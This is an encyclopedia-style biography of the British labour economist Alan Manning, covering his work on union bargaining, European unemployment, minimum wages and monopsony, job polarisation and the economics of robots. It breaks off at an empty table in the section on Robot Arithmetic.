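# Alan Manning: labour economist and policy adviser

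## Education, academic career and early research, from 1978

Alan Manning (born 1960) is a British labour economist who studies jobs, pay and unemployment. He has taught at the London School of Economics (LSE) since 1989. In his book *Monopsony in Motion* (2003), he argues that ordinary employers have some power to set wages rather than simply paying a market rate. His most cited article, "Lousy and Lovely Jobs" (2007, with Maarten Goos), showed that the best-paid and worst-paid occupations had grown as a share of British employment while those in between had shrunk. He has also worked for decades on minimum wages and, more recently, on immigration. From October 2016 to January 2020 he chaired the Migration Advisory Committee (MAC), the independent body that advises the UK government on immigration policy.

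### Career and honours

Manning took his first degree at Clare College, Cambridge, between 1978 and 1981, then moved to Nuffield College, Oxford, for an MPhil (1983) and a doctorate (1985). His doctoral supervisor was James Mirrlees, who later shared a Nobel prize for work on incentives when one party to a deal knows something the other does not. Some of Manning's first papers are close to that subject, including one from 1986 about the profitability of private information in unionised firms.

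The dates of his posts come from the CV on his LSE web page (Manning 2020). He became a lecturer at Birkbeck College in London in October 1984, a year before his doctorate, and moved to LSE as a lecturer in October 1989. LSE made him a reader (a senior British rank just below professor) in 1993 and a professor in 1997. He was a visitor at Berkeley, Stockholm, Paris, Princeton and MIT, edited the *Journal of Labor Economics* from 2004 to 2011, and headed the LSE economics department from 2009 to 2012. From 2004 to 2011 he sat on the NHS Pay Review Body, which recommends pay for most staff of Britain's health service. He joined the MAC as an ordinary member in 2015 and became its chair a year later.

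Sources differ on his posts at the Centre for Economic Performance (CEP), a large research centre at LSE that divides its work into programmes. According to his CV, he directed the Labour Markets and Community programmes from 2000 to 2016. The government's profile page, *Professor Alan Manning*, lists only the Community programme, although it already includes the MAC chairmanship among his previous roles. The heading of CEP's *Alan Manning* page is "Programme Director, Labour", but the biography below it describes him as co-director of a programme on Community and Wellbeing. CEP's staff list, *People*, agrees with the heading. He therefore now directs the Labour programme, and the biography looks out of date. The date of the change is unclear.

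The US-based Society of Labor Economists elected him a Fellow in 2014. The title is for "contributions of unusual distinction to the field", according to the society's *SOLE Fellows*, which lists only one other Fellow elected that year, Enrico Moretti. The European Economic Association made him a Fellow in 2021. He had given its Marshall Lecture the summer before, on how to measure employers' power over pay. His earlier named lectures include the Adam Smith Lecture of the European Association of Labour Economists (Paris, 2002) and the Review of Economic Studies Lecture (Warwick, 2003). More recently, he gave LSE's Lionel Robbins Memorial Lectures, a series of three on immigration policy. The last was on 16 February 2026, according to the Centre for Economic Performance's *Public Events*.

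### The competitive model of wages

In most of his research, Manning starts from or disputes one textbook account of how wages are set. The account can be illustrated by a town with many cafés and many people able to work in them, where everyone knows what each café pays and workers can change employer freely. Only one wage can last there. A café that offered less would lose its staff to other cafés. A café that offered more would waste money, since it can already hire as many people as it wants at the going rate. So each café takes the wage as given and decides only how many people to employ.

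That decision depends on the marginal revenue product, which is the extra revenue that one more worker brings to a firm. Suppose the going wage is £100 a day. A first worker adds £180 a day to the café's revenue, a second adds £140, a third £100 and a fourth £70. The café hires three people and stops, because the fourth would cost more than he or she brought in. In symbols, a firm that earns revenue $R(L)$ from $L$ workers and pays each of them $w$ chooses $L$ to make $R(L) - wL$ as large as possible, and the best choice satisfies

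$$R'(L) = w.$$

The left-hand side is the marginal revenue product, which equals the wage. If the wage rises to £110, the café keeps two workers and lets the third go.

This result depends on an assumption about how workers respond when a single firm changes its pay. Economists measure the response by the labour supply elasticity to the firm, which is the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows when it alone raises its wage by 1%. If the elasticity is 5, a firm with 200 workers would in time have 210 if it raised pay by 1%, and about 190 if it cut pay by 1%. In the town of cafés the elasticity is infinite, so a firm that cut pay by even a penny would lose all its workers.

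No real labour market matches this model exactly, and some differ from it greatly. The NHS employs most of Britain's nurses, so a nurse who dislikes the pay there has few other places to work. The model's defenders claimed only that competition between employers is strong enough to make its predictions roughly right, which is an empirical question. Manning did not study that question in earnest until the 1990s. His first research concerned a different gap in the model, which does not allow for bargaining. Around 1980, when he was a student, about half of British employees belonged to a trade union.

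### Bargaining with unions

A union that negotiates for a firm's whole workforce can push the wage above the going rate. The effect on jobs depends on what the two sides negotiate, and by the mid-1980s economists had several models with different predictions. In the monopoly union model, the union sets the wage and the firm then decides how many people to employ. In the right-to-manage model, the two sides bargain over the wage, but the firm still decides employment. In the efficient bargaining model, they bargain over wages and employment together.

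The last of these models addresses a flaw in the other two. If the union wins £100 a day for workers who could earn £60 elsewhere, a firm that sets employment alone hires until one more worker would add just £100 to revenue. The next worker would add nearly £100 and give up only £60 by coming, so the firm and union miss a joint gain of almost £40. Both sides could do better with more jobs at a slightly lower wage, and if they can bargain over employment, they should keep adding jobs until the marginal revenue product falls to £60.

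Manning's "An Integration of Trade Union Models in a Sequential Bargaining Framework" (*Economic Journal*, 1987) presents a single model that includes the rival models as special cases. The union and the firm bargain first over the wage and then over employment, and the union's bargaining power may differ between the two stages. This power is $p$ in the wage stage and $q$ in the employment stage, each on a scale from 0 (the firm decides alone) to 1 (the union does). The wage comes first because a wage agreement typically holds for a year or more, while decisions about hiring and redundancies come up all the time.

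A simple version shows how this works. Let the union care about its members' total gain over what they could earn elsewhere, $L(w-b)$, where $b$ is the outside wage, and let the firm care about profit, $R(L) - wL$. The usual way to model a bargain is to suppose that the parties maximise the product of their gains, each raised to the power of its bargaining strength. Working backwards, as one must in a sequential game, the employment stage gives

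$$R'(L) = w - \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{R(L)-wL}{L}.$$

With $q = 0$ the last term vanishes and the firm hires until the marginal revenue product equals the wage. This is the right-to-manage model, or the monopoly union model if $p = 1$ as well. When the union has some influence over employment, the firm employs more people than it would choose to at that wage, and the excess rises with profit per worker. If the union is equally strong at both stages ($p = q$, somewhere between 0 and 1), the wage set in the first stage reduces the right-hand side to $b$. Employment is then at the efficient level, as if the parties had settled the wage and employment together, whereas any other combination of $p$ and $q$ leaves some possible gain unrealised.

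So "union power" covers two kinds of power, which can have opposite effects on employment. More power over the wage reduces employment if the firm is still free to choose how many people it employs, while more power over employment protects jobs at any given wage. A government that weakened unions could not predict the effect on employment without knowing which kind of power it was reducing. This had some practical relevance in 1980s Britain, where the government was weakening unions.

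The model alone does not determine the values of $p$ and $q$. Most of the 247 items in *Manning, Alan*, LSE's list of his publications, came later, but the entries for the following years show him working on that question and related ones. In 1991 he and George Alogoskoufis, later Greece's finance minister, published tests of the alternative bargaining models on aggregate British data. With Ben Lockwood he studied bargaining when it is costly for firms to change the size of their workforce (1989) and the effect of the tax system on wage-setting (1993). By 1994 he was examining how robust the microeconomic theory of the trade union was.

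### Why European unemployment lasted

Alogoskoufis and Manning had already worked together on the larger question of why unemployment in Western Europe was so persistent. Unemployment rose across the industrial world after the oil-price rises of 1973 and 1979. It came down again fairly soon in the United States, but in much of Western Europe it was still high in the second half of the 1980s, years after the shocks.

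In "On the Persistence of Unemployment" (*Economic Policy*, 1988), they attributed much of this persistence to two kinds of slow adjustment. One is in the pay that workers expect. Suppose that real pay has grown by 4% a year for a generation and that productivity growth then drops to 2%. Firms can now afford rises of only 2%. If workers and their unions still expect 4%, labour costs grow faster than productivity and firms cut jobs, until unemployment is high enough to weaken workers' bargaining power and bring settlements down. If expectations adjust within a year, the period of high unemployment is short, but if they take a decade, it may last that long too.

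Recruitment, training and redundancy all cost money, so firms also move gradually towards the workforce they want. As a result, employment is slow to recover even after pay has come back into line.

The combined effect is easiest to see in a formula. Let $u^*$ be the rate to which unemployment tends in the long run, and let a share $\rho$ of any gap survive from one year to the next:

$$u_t - u^* = \rho\,(u_{t-1} - u^*).$$

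If $\rho$ is 0.5, half of the rise in unemployment is gone after a year. If $\rho$ is 0.9, that takes between six and seven years. If $\rho$ is 1, a temporary shock raises unemployment permanently, which economists call hysteresis.

The difference between 0.9 and 1 mattered a great deal. With slow adjustment, European unemployment would eventually fall without help, though the people out of work would suffer badly in the meantime. With full hysteresis it would not, so the case for governments to step in was much stronger. It is hard to tell the two apart from aggregate figures, because each country has only one history, with a couple of large shocks, and over a few noisy years a slow return looks much like no return. The explanation based on slow wage expectations has one advantage, which is that it suggests why countries hit by similar shocks fared so differently. A second paper by the pair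 that year compared wage-setting in Europe, Japan and the United States. Manning returned to the subject in a 1999 survey of long-term unemployment in Europe, written with Stephen Machin, an economist who became his most frequent co-author and now directs CEP.

### The part-time pay penalty

Manning has also published studies on differences in pay and unemployment between men and women. One of them, *The part-time pay penalty for women in Britain* (Manning and Petrongolo, 2008), began as a 2004 report for the British government's Women and Equality Unit. Women who worked part-time earned on average about 25% less per hour than women who worked full-time, and the gap had widened greatly over the previous 30 years.

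Manning and Petrongolo started with the raw pay gap between women working part-time and full-time, then measured how much of it remained when they compared women who were alike in some respect. They could trace the gap back to the 1970s in two large official sources, the New Earnings Survey and the Labour Force Survey. Adjusting for standard demographic differences halved the penalty, to about 12%. Very little remained when they also compared women in the same occupation.

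The penalty can be real even when it does not appear in a comparison within occupations. A manager who wants to work three days a week after having a child may find that no firm offers management jobs on those terms, and take a job in a shop. If part-time and full-time shop assistants earn the same hourly wage, the comparison does not capture the large pay cut she took to go part-time. The result does show that the penalty arose mostly because the better-paid occupations had few part-time jobs, rather than because employers paid part-timers less for the same work. Averages of this kind cannot show how many women were in the manager's position and how many would have worked in low-paid occupations anyway.

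In the working-paper version, Manning and Petrongolo (2007) attribute the widening partly to growing segregation between the occupations of part-time and full-time women and partly to the general growth of wage inequality. As wage inequality grows, people concentrated in low-paid occupations fall further behind the rest, whatever their hours.

The findings suggest that equal-treatment rules can do little to narrow the gap, because they compare people doing similar jobs, where the gap was already small. The original report, *The part-time pay penalty* (Manning and Petrongolo, 2004), found little sign that the national minimum wage, the regulations on part-time workers or the right to request flexible working had narrowed the gap, though Manning and Petrongolo thought it too early for a firm verdict. Three years later they said more bluntly that policy had had little effect. In 2004 they had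 recommended a stronger right for women to move between full-time and part-time work without losing their existing job, which would have let the manager in the example go down to three days a week and stay a manager.

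## Minimum wages and employers' power over pay, from 1994

In the competitive model, a minimum wage above the going rate must reduce employment. In the early 1990s several economists looked for this effect and did not find it. The best-known study, by David Card and Alan Krueger (1994), compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had just raised its minimum wage, with restaurants over the border in Pennsylvania, which had not. New Jersey's restaurants had not cut jobs relative to Pennsylvania's. In a review of *Monopsony in Motion*, Bazen (2004) described results like this as clearly at odds with the view that firms take wages as given, and credited them with reviving interest in monopsony. Manning first added British evidence and later proposed a general explanation for the findings.

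### The Wages Councils

Britain had no national minimum wage at the time. It had Wages Councils, which set legal minimum rates in certain low-paid industries such as catering, retailing and hairdressing. Winston Churchill started the system in 1909. During the 1980s the Councils' rates fell well behind average pay, and in 1993 the government abolished them, leaving a legal minimum only in agriculture. Researchers could therefore study the effect of lowering minimum wages instead of raising them. If minimum wages destroy jobs, reducing or removing them should create some.

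Machin and Manning (1994), in *The Effects of Minimum Wages on Wage Dispersion and Employment*, used the New Earnings Survey to measure each Council's "toughness", the ratio of its minimum to the average wage. An industry with a £2 minimum and £3 average pay has a toughness of 0.67. If the minimum rises to £3 and average pay to £5, toughness falls to 0.6, even though the minimum has gone up by half. As toughness declined, pay became markedly more unequal, in significant part because of the weaker minimums, with no corresponding rise in employment. Their estimates suggested that the minimum wage had either no effect on jobs or a positive one. An earlier version, *Minimum wages* (1992), found the positive link strongest in catering.

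A positive correlation has to be interpreted with care, because a Council might well have agreed to higher rates when its industry was thriving and hiring anyway. In *The effect of minimum wages on employment*, Dickens, Machin and Manning (1999) studied the Councils again over a longer period, 1975 to 1992, including the years before the decline. They again found that higher minimums compressed the distribution of earnings without reducing employment. They also set out a model in which employers have some monopsony power, so a minimum wage can lower employment, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the level of the minimum.

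### Care homes and the national minimum wage

In April 1999 a Labour government introduced a national minimum wage of £3.60 an hour for most adults. This was about 46% of median hourly pay, low enough that it had little effect on most firms. In residential care homes, however, it affected 40% of workers, according to *Spikes and spill-overs* (Manning and Dickens, 2004). The sector was therefore a good place to study whether the minimum wage would reduce employment.

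CEP had sent questionnaires to every care home listed in a business directory, 11,365 of them in the nine months before the change and 11,036 in the nine months after. About a fifth replied, which Georgiadis (2013), in *Efficiency Wages and the Economic Effects of the Minimum Wage*, considered reasonable for a postal survey. Because the law applied everywhere, the researchers had no unaffected area to use as a comparison. Instead they calculated a "wage gap" for each home, the percentage its wage bill would have to rise to bring all staff up to the legal minimum. A home that paid all its staff £3.40 had a gap of about 6%, while a home that already paid everyone more than £3.60 had a gap of zero. If the minimum wage reduced employment, homes with bigger gaps should have cut more staff.

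Machin, Manning and Rahman (2002), in *Where the minimum wage bites hard*, found very large effects on pay at the bottom, some evidence of reductions in employment and hours, and no effect on whether care homes closed. In the version published in 2003, they judged the job losses small given how much wages had risen. Machin and Wilson (2004), in *Minimum wages in a low-wage labour market*, studied the same sector after the minimum wage rose in October 2001. They again found sizeable wage effects, some evidence of lower employment, and no detectable effect on home closures.

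Part of the money for higher wages came from the owners, since Georgiadis cites later work by Draca, Machin and Van Reenen that found a fall in care homes' profits. Georgiadis also found that homes with bigger wage gaps cut the number of supervisors relative to the staff they supervised, possibly because better-paid workers have more to lose from being sacked and need less watching. Residents may also lose out, in a way that a count of jobs doesn't measure. After Britain sharply raised the minimum for workers aged 25 and over in 2016, the quality of care in English care homes worsened most where the new rate affected pay most, according to a VoxEU column that compared inspectors' ratings.

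### Why a pay cut does not empty the firm

Manning opens *Monopsony in Motion* by asking what happens if an employer cuts wages by one cent. In the competitive model, every worker leaves at once. In reality, changing jobs takes time and money, so only a few workers leave sooner than they would have and only some possible recruits go elsewhere. An employer can therefore pay somewhat less than its rivals and keep most of its staff.

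The word "monopsony" means a single buyer, and economists had long taught it as a curiosity about towns with one mine. Manning's version applies even where there are many employers. He explained why in a later handbook chapter, *Imperfect Competition in the Labour Market* (2010). Finding an employer is easy, he wrote, and he could probably see ten from his office window. It is much harder to find one that is recruiting and offers a perfect substitute for the present job, with the same commute, convenient hours and a tolerable boss. He compared jobs to stars, which look close together only because the eye flattens three dimensions into two.

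The consequence for pay follows from one piece of algebra. Suppose a firm must pay a wage $w(L)$ to keep $L$ workers, and that $w$ rises with $L$. Its profit is $R(L) - w(L)L$, and the best choice of $L$ satisfies

$$R'(L) = w + w'(L)\,L.$$

The extra term is the whole difference from the competitive case. To attract one more worker the firm has to offer slightly more, and it then pays slightly more to everyone it already employs. Write $e$ for the labour supply elasticity to the firm, which is $\frac{w}{L\,w'(L)}$. The condition becomes $R'(L) = w(1 + 1/e)$, or

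$$w = R'(L)\cdot\frac{e}{1+e}.$$

If the elasticity is infinite, workers receive their full marginal revenue product. If it is 5, they receive five-sixths, and if it is 2, they receive two-thirds. The gap between the marginal revenue product and the wage is called the markdown.

### A minimum wage under monopsony

An invented firm shows how this affects the argument about minimum wages. To employ $L$ people, it must pay each of them $w = 4 + 0.1L$ pounds an hour, and the marginal revenue product is $16 - 0.1L$. Without a minimum wage, the firm hires only 40 people, at £8 an hour, even though the last of them adds £12 an hour to revenue. To hire a 41st, it would have to pay that worker £8.10 and give the other 40 an extra 10p each, another £4. This would add £12.10 an hour to the wage bill and £11.90 to revenue.

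Now suppose the law sets a minimum of £10. The firm must already pay everyone £10, so the 41st worker adds only £10 to its costs, and hiring that person becomes profitable. The firm keeps hiring until no one else will work for £10 or it has no more work worth paying £10 for.

| Minimum wage | People willing to work there | People the firm would want at that wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (firm pays £8) | 40 | not applicable | 40 |
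| £10 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| £12 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| £13 | 90 | 30 | 30 |

At £10 the firm employs 50% more people than it did with no minimum. At £12 it employs the original 40 people, each earning £4 more, and above that the minimum reduces employment, as the textbook predicts. Two economists can therefore disagree about the effect of a £12 minimum and both be right. It doesn't reduce employment compared with having no minimum, but raising the minimum from £10 to £12 would eliminate a third of the jobs. A finding that one rise had no effect is therefore little guide to the effect of the next.

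### Measuring the elasticity

None of this matters much if $e$ is 50. Manning's method for estimating it uses the flow of people in and out of firms. A firm's workforce is steady when the number of recruits each year, $H$, equals the number who leave, which is the quit rate $q$ times the workforce. So $L = H(w)/q(w)$, and

$$e = \varepsilon_H - \varepsilon_q,$$

where $\varepsilon_H$ and $\varepsilon_q$ are the percentage changes in recruits and in the quit rate when the firm raises pay by 1%. The second is negative, so subtracting it adds to $e$. Take a firm of 200 that loses and replaces 40 people a year. If a 10% pay rise brings it 44 recruits a year instead of 40 and cuts the quit rate from 20% to 18%, the workforce will eventually settle at about 244. It has grown by 22%, which puts the elasticity at about 2.

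Quits are easy to observe in surveys that follow workers over time, but the effect of pay on recruitment is harder to measure because nobody sees the people who would have joined a firm for more money. Manning used the fact that one firm's recruit is often another firm's quit. If all moves are between employers, recruitment and quits should respond to pay by about the same amount, so doubling the estimated response of quits gives the combined response. He allowed separately for people who were out of work when hired.

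His figure for Britain was about 0.75. With that figure, the formula implies that workers get 43% of their marginal revenue product, which is hard to believe of the whole economy. The figure may be too low partly because a worker's pay reflects skill and luck as well as the employer's policy. A highly skilled person on £30 an hour is not necessarily paid more than other firms would offer, so comparing quits with individual wages makes workers look less responsive to pay than they are. When Ihsaan Bassier, Arindrajit Dube and Suresh Naidu isolated the part of pay that depends on the employer, in "Monopsony in Movers" (2022), they found considerably larger elasticities, though still far from infinite.

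### Reviews and objections

Reviewers took the book seriously, including those with doubts. Michael Rizzo wrote in the *Industrial and Labor Relations Review* that "even skeptical readers will not be able to dismiss his theory lightly". Kuhn (2004), in *Is monopsony the right way to model labor markets*, identified the claim underlying the whole argument, that search frictions force even a small firm to pay more if it wants to grow.

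That claim is open to challenge because firms can also grow by advertising more or hiring a recruitment agency. If doubling the recruitment budget doubles the number of recruits at the same wage, an extra worker costs the firm no more than the previous one, and the argument that a minimum wage can create jobs fails. Manning's "A Generalised Model of Monopsony" (*Economic Journal*, 2006) addresses this objection by allowing firms to spend on pay, recruitment or both. In that model, firms still have monopsony power if recruitment costs per head rise as they hire more people, and Manning found evidence of this in British data on hiring costs. The model makes the theory more realistic, but also more dependent on hiring costs, which few firms record well.

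The internet poses another difficulty, because if employers' power comes from the trouble of finding another job, easier access to information should have destroyed much of it. Manning acknowledged in the 2010 chapter that the share of unemployed British job-seekers who looked online had risen from 48% to 79% between 2005 and 2009. He doubted that outcomes had changed nearly as much, and cited work by Kuhn himself, with Mikal Skuterud, which found that people who searched online did not find jobs faster. But when Kuhn and Hani Mansour repeated the exercise with data from 2008 and 2009, they found that online searchers spent about 25% less time unemployed. This later finding does less to weaken Manning's deeper answer, which is that listing more vacancies online doesn't bring any of them closer to workers' homes.

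### How much power employers have

For his 2021 review of the field, *Monopsony in labor markets*, Manning had far more evidence to draw on than in 2003, and he concluded that employers have considerable monopsony power. The exact amount is less settled. In a meta-analysis published the same year, Anna Sokolova and Todd Sorensen collected 1,320 estimates of the elasticity from 53 studies. They found that the estimates varied greatly with the method, and that researchers tended to leave out those with the "wrong" sign, which makes labour markets look more competitive than they are.

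Two large American studies from 2022 show how much estimates of employers' power over pay vary. José Azar, Steven Berry and Ioana Marinescu used applications on a job website to measure how strongly higher pay attracts applicants. They estimated an average elasticity of 4.8, which means that workers get about 83% of their marginal revenue product. Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein used production records from manufacturing plants and estimated that workers get 65%. Both figures are well below the 100% that the competitive model predicts, but the first implies a moderate markdown and the second a very large one, so the size of the markdown remains uncertain.

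Kline (2025) explains in *Labor Market Monopsony* that paying workers less than their marginal revenue product need not be inefficient. If every firm marks down pay by the same proportion and the number of people in work is fixed, workers may still end up in the same firms as they would under competition. Output is then the same, but owners are richer and workers poorer. Inefficiency arises when markdowns differ between firms or when low pay keeps people out of work.

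Manning's most recent test of the idea starts from payroll records, in which far more Americans earn exactly $10.00 an hour than $9.90 or $10.10. In "Monopsony and Employer Misoptimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers" (*American Economic Review*, 2025), Dube, Manning and Naidu consider two explanations. Workers might see $9.99 as much less than $10.00, as shoppers are said to do with prices, in which case a firm that rounds up would see a jump in recruits. Or employers might like round numbers. To separate the two, they offered people on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks the same task at randomly varied rates around 10 cents. Willingness to work did not jump at 10 cents, and they also found no jump at round numbers in records of workers and firms in Oregon.

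The remaining explanation is that employers choose round-number wages. In a competitive market, a firm that rounded down would lose its staff, but a firm with monopsony power loses little profit by setting slightly the wrong wage. The hypothetical firm above makes a profit of £240 an hour at its most profitable wage of £8. If the manager carelessly pays £8.50, profit falls to £236.25, a loss of under 2%. The study does not establish why managers prefer round numbers, but it is hard to explain how they can act on that preference if the market dictates the wage.

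### Minimum wages and jobs now

Manning (2021), in *The Elusive Employment Effect of the Minimum Wage*, returned to the question he had started with. He analysed data on American teenagers, the group economists have studied most, by state and quarter from 1979 to 2019. He used seven methods common in the literature, which differed mainly in how they allowed for other economic trends in each state or region.

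In all seven versions, a 10% rise in the minimum wage raised teenagers' average pay by 2% to 2.5%. The employment results varied. The simplest version showed a 2.8% fall in teenage employment for the same rise. One other version also showed a significant fall, and the remaining five showed small increases that Manning could not distinguish from zero. He compared the dispute to trench warfare, "complete with six feet of mud", over a group that supplied only about 2% of American working hours.

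David Neumark has long taken the opposing side. In *Myth or Measurement*, Neumark and Shirley (2021) assembled the American studies published since the early 1990s and identified each study's main estimate of the effect on employment, usually by asking the researchers. Nearly 80% of the estimates were negative. The evidence of job loss was stronger for teenagers, young adults and less-educated workers, and stronger still in studies that followed the workers directly affected. It was less one-sided for low-wage industries.

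Their count is strong evidence against the claim that the research finds no effect, but it cannot settle the matter because many of those studies share methods. If the simplest version of Manning's analysis is biased, fifty papers that use it will share the bias. Neumark and his co-authors reply that elaborate controls for local trends can remove a real effect along with the bias. The complaint in lecture slides from the Hoover Institution (2022) that "economists can't even agree on what we disagree about" is partly justified.

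On balance, recent work is closer to Manning's position. Arindrajit Dube and Attila Lindner conclude in a long survey, *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century* (2024), that minimum wages have had limited direct effects on employment. Monopsony is only one possible reason. Manning lists others that would apply even in a fairly competitive market. Higher pay reduces staff turnover, which saves on hiring and training, and a local café's customers may accept slightly higher prices when every café in town has to charge them. A small employment effect alone is therefore weak evidence for monopsony, and direct estimates of the elasticity are stronger.

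Every economist in this dispute accepts that a high enough minimum would destroy jobs, and a few studies seem to have found such losses. When Hungary raised its minimum from 35% to 50% of median pay in 2001, employment grew more slowly at the firms most affected, although the effect was small. In Denmark, where the minimum jumps by 40% on a worker's 18th birthday, employment falls by a third at that age. Employers there can replace an 18-year-old with a 17-year-old, so the figure probably overstates the effect of a general rise. Manning wants researchers to find out how high minimum wages can go before employment falls, instead of asking whether they reduce it at all. Britain is testing this with its main rate, which rose from about 46% of median hourly pay in 1999 to two-thirds in 2024.

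## Job polarisation, robots and AI, from 2003

Alongside his work on the minimum wage, Manning began in the early 2000s to study how many low-paid jobs there were and why some kinds were becoming more common.

Most labour economists at the time attributed rising wage inequality to skill-biased technical change, meaning that new technology raises demand for workers in proportion to their skill. If this hypothesis is right, the best-paid occupations should grow fastest and the worst-paid should grow slowest.

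### Lousy and lovely jobs

In *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, Goos and Manning (2004) tested this prediction on about 370 British occupations. The paper first circulated in 2003 and appeared in a journal in 2007. It used the New Earnings Survey, in which employers report the pay of people whose National Insurance number ends in 14. That survey misses many part-timers who earn too little to pay National Insurance, so Goos and Manning also used the smaller Labour Force Survey.

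They ranked the occupations by median hourly pay and divided them into ten groups, each with a tenth of all workers in 1979. By 1999 the two best-paid groups had a much larger share of employment, the worst-paid group had a slightly larger one, and the middle had shrunk. They called this job polarisation.

They also fitted a curve to the data,

$$\Delta n_j = \beta_0 + \beta_1 w_j + \beta_2 w_j^2,$$

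where $\Delta n_j$ is the change in the logarithm of employment in occupation $j$ and $w_j$ is the logarithm of its initial median pay. Skill-biased technical change predicts a curve that rises all the way. With $\beta_1$ at about −4.5 and $\beta_2$ at about 2.1, the estimated curve falls first and then rises, and 53% of workers were in occupations on the falling part. The spread of part-time work does not explain this, since the result was similar when they counted hours instead of people. The pattern was stronger among men than among women.

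| Occupation | Pay in 1979 (all workers = 100) | Employed in 1979 | Employed in 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care assistants and attendants | 77 | 104,000 | 539,000 | +419% |
| Software engineers | 164 | 34,000 | 172,000 | +405% |
| Educational assistants | 74 | 45,000 | 174,000 | +286% |
| Financial institution and office managers | 148 | 107,000 | 323,000 | +201% |
| Checkout operators | 65 | 113,000 | 219,000 | +94% |
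| Cleaners | 70 | 855,000 | 649,000 | −24% |
| Print preparers | 112 | 49,000 | 12,000 | −75% |
| Grinding machine setters and operators | 117 | 56,000 | 8,000 | −86% |

If technology simply favours skill, the growth in jobs for software engineers is easy to explain, but the growth in jobs for care assistants is hard to explain. To explain both, Goos and Manning turned to the routinisation hypothesis, which David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had just proposed. The hypothesis is that computers replace tasks that follow set rules, such as book-keeping and typesetting. These tasks require precision, so they were never the worst-paid work. Filling shelves needs only the hand-eye coordination that nearly everyone has, but it is extremely difficult for machines.

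American data on job content supported the link between routine work and middling pay. In the middle third of the pay distribution, 63% of workers had jobs with more routine mental work than average, compared with 37% in the bottom third and 43% in the top third. Non-routine manual work was most common in the bottom third.

The hypothesis also helps explain the growth of non-manual work, which seemed to favour the older theory. Clerks count as non-manual workers, and industries employed fewer of them, which lowered their share of British employment by 5.4 percentage points. But the shift from manufacturing to services, which employ more clerks, added back 3.3 points and hid much of the decline.

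But growth at the bottom was modest. Of the ten lowest-paid sizeable occupations, four shrank, including hairdressing, although computers had not replaced hairdressers. Employment in the ten together grew by 15%, compared with 12% for total employment. Some of the steepest falls were not in middling jobs or caused by computers. Coalface workers were among the best-paid manual workers in 1979, and more than nine in ten of their jobs disappeared as Britain closed its mines.

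### How much inequality this explains

To measure the effect on pay inequality, Goos and Manning took the 1976 workforce and changed the size of each occupation to match later years, leaving pay as it was. This gave care assistants more weight and machine setters less. By 1995, this change alone accounted for 33% of the rise in the gap between median pay and pay a tenth of the way up the distribution. It accounted for 54% of the rise in the gap between the median and pay nine-tenths of the way up. The journal version, *Lousy and lovely jobs* (Goos and Manning, 2007), gives the figures as one-third and one-half and adds that factors other than routinisation may also matter.

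When they also let the median pay of each occupation change, they could explain 51% of the rise in the lower half and 79% in the upper half. But pay in the worst jobs had fallen relative to pay in middling jobs. If employers wanted more care assistants and fewer clerks, a competitive market should have raised care assistants' pay relative to clerks'.

An influx of workers could have held down pay in the worst jobs, but Goos and Manning found that the growing number of women at work and the changing age of the workforce explained little, and immigration in the 1980s was too small to have had much effect. They suggested that weaker unions, falling minimum wages and less generous benefits might have held pay down, but left the question for later work. This fits Manning's earlier finding that pay became more unequal as the Wages Councils' minimums fell behind.

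### Europe, and the case against polarisation

Goos and Manning then worked with Anna Salomons to look for the same pattern abroad. Their "Explaining Job Polarization" (*American Economic Review*, 2014) covers 16 Western European countries from 1993 to 2010. The share of employment in middle-paid occupations fell by about 9 percentage points, while the share in the best-paid occupations rose by nearly 6 points and the share in the worst-paid by nearly 4. They attributed this mainly to technology replacing routine work, and much less to firms moving work overseas.

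A pattern common to many countries suggests a common cause, but it doesn't show that the cause is computers. David Autor and David Dorn tested this better in *Inequality and Specialization* by comparing local labour markets within the United States. Both jobs and pay polarised after 1980 in places that had started out with more routine work.

The main British counter-evidence is about pay. Holmes and Mayhew (2012), in *The Changing Shape of the UK Job Market*, confirmed that middling occupations had declined, but found that wages had polarised far less than job titles. Researchers usually rank each occupation once, by its pay at the start of the period, so managers count as having good jobs however little they later earn. In retail and wholesale, the proportion of managers earning under £400 a week in real terms rose from 37% in 2000 to 58% in 2008. At the bottom of the pay distribution,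 the decline of unions seemed to have affected pay far more than the shift between occupations had.

Job titles also cause problems in American data. In *Are the New Jobs Good Jobs?*, Katharine Abraham and James Spletzer compared a survey of households with a survey of employers. Both show slow growth in middle-wage jobs, but the household survey shows more growth in high-wage jobs and less in low-wage jobs, largely because it records a faster increase in managers. Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn (2022) sorted American workers by their individual inflation-adjusted wages rather than by job title. They found that since 1973 the share of workers in the middle had fallen and the share at the top had grown, but the share at the bottom had also fallen slightly.

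The decline of routine middling occupations is therefore well established. It is much less certain that this decline pushed more people into low pay.

### Robot Arithmetic

Routinisation divides workers into winners and losers. By the mid-2010s many writers feared something worse, that robots and AI would leave workers as a whole poorer. In *Robot Arithmetic* (2017), Manning and Francesco Caselli, a macroeconomist at LSE, examined this fear with formal models, writing mainly for scientists who did not know much economics. The final version (Caselli and Manning, 2019) opened the first issue of *American Economic Review: Insights*.

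They assume that doubling every input doubles output and that competition keeps prices equal to costs. They also assume that the number of workers is fixed, but that firms can obtain any amount of capital at a constant interest rate. They compare the economy before a new technology arrives with the economy after it has fully adjusted, and leave out the transition.

In the simplest case there is one product and one type of worker. Let $F(L,K,\theta)$ be the output of $L$ workers and $K$ units of capital with technology $\theta$, and let $c$ be the yearly cost of a unit of capital. Whatever capital does not receive goes to workers:

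$$wL = F(L,K,\theta) - cK.$$

Better technology raises $F$ directly. It may also lead firms to use more capital, but they already use it up to the point where another unit adds exactly $c$ to output. A small change in $K$ therefore adds as much to costs as to output, and the two cancel. If $c$ stays the same,

$$L\frac{dw}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} > 0,$$

so the wage rises. It doesn't matter whether the technology replaces workers or makes them more useful. Owners of capital cannot hold on to the gain, because others can supply more capital at the going rate. Nobody can supply more workers, so the gain goes to labour, the only fixed factor.

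An invented example shows why it matters so much that capital adjusts. Suppose output per worker is $y = k^{0.5}$, where $k$ is capital per worker, and each unit of capital costs 0.1 a year. Firms then choose $k = 25$. A new technology changes the formula to $y = 0.8k^{0.6}$, which gives capital a bigger role.

| | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Earnings of a unit of capital | Wage | Labour's share |
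|---|---|---|---|---|---|
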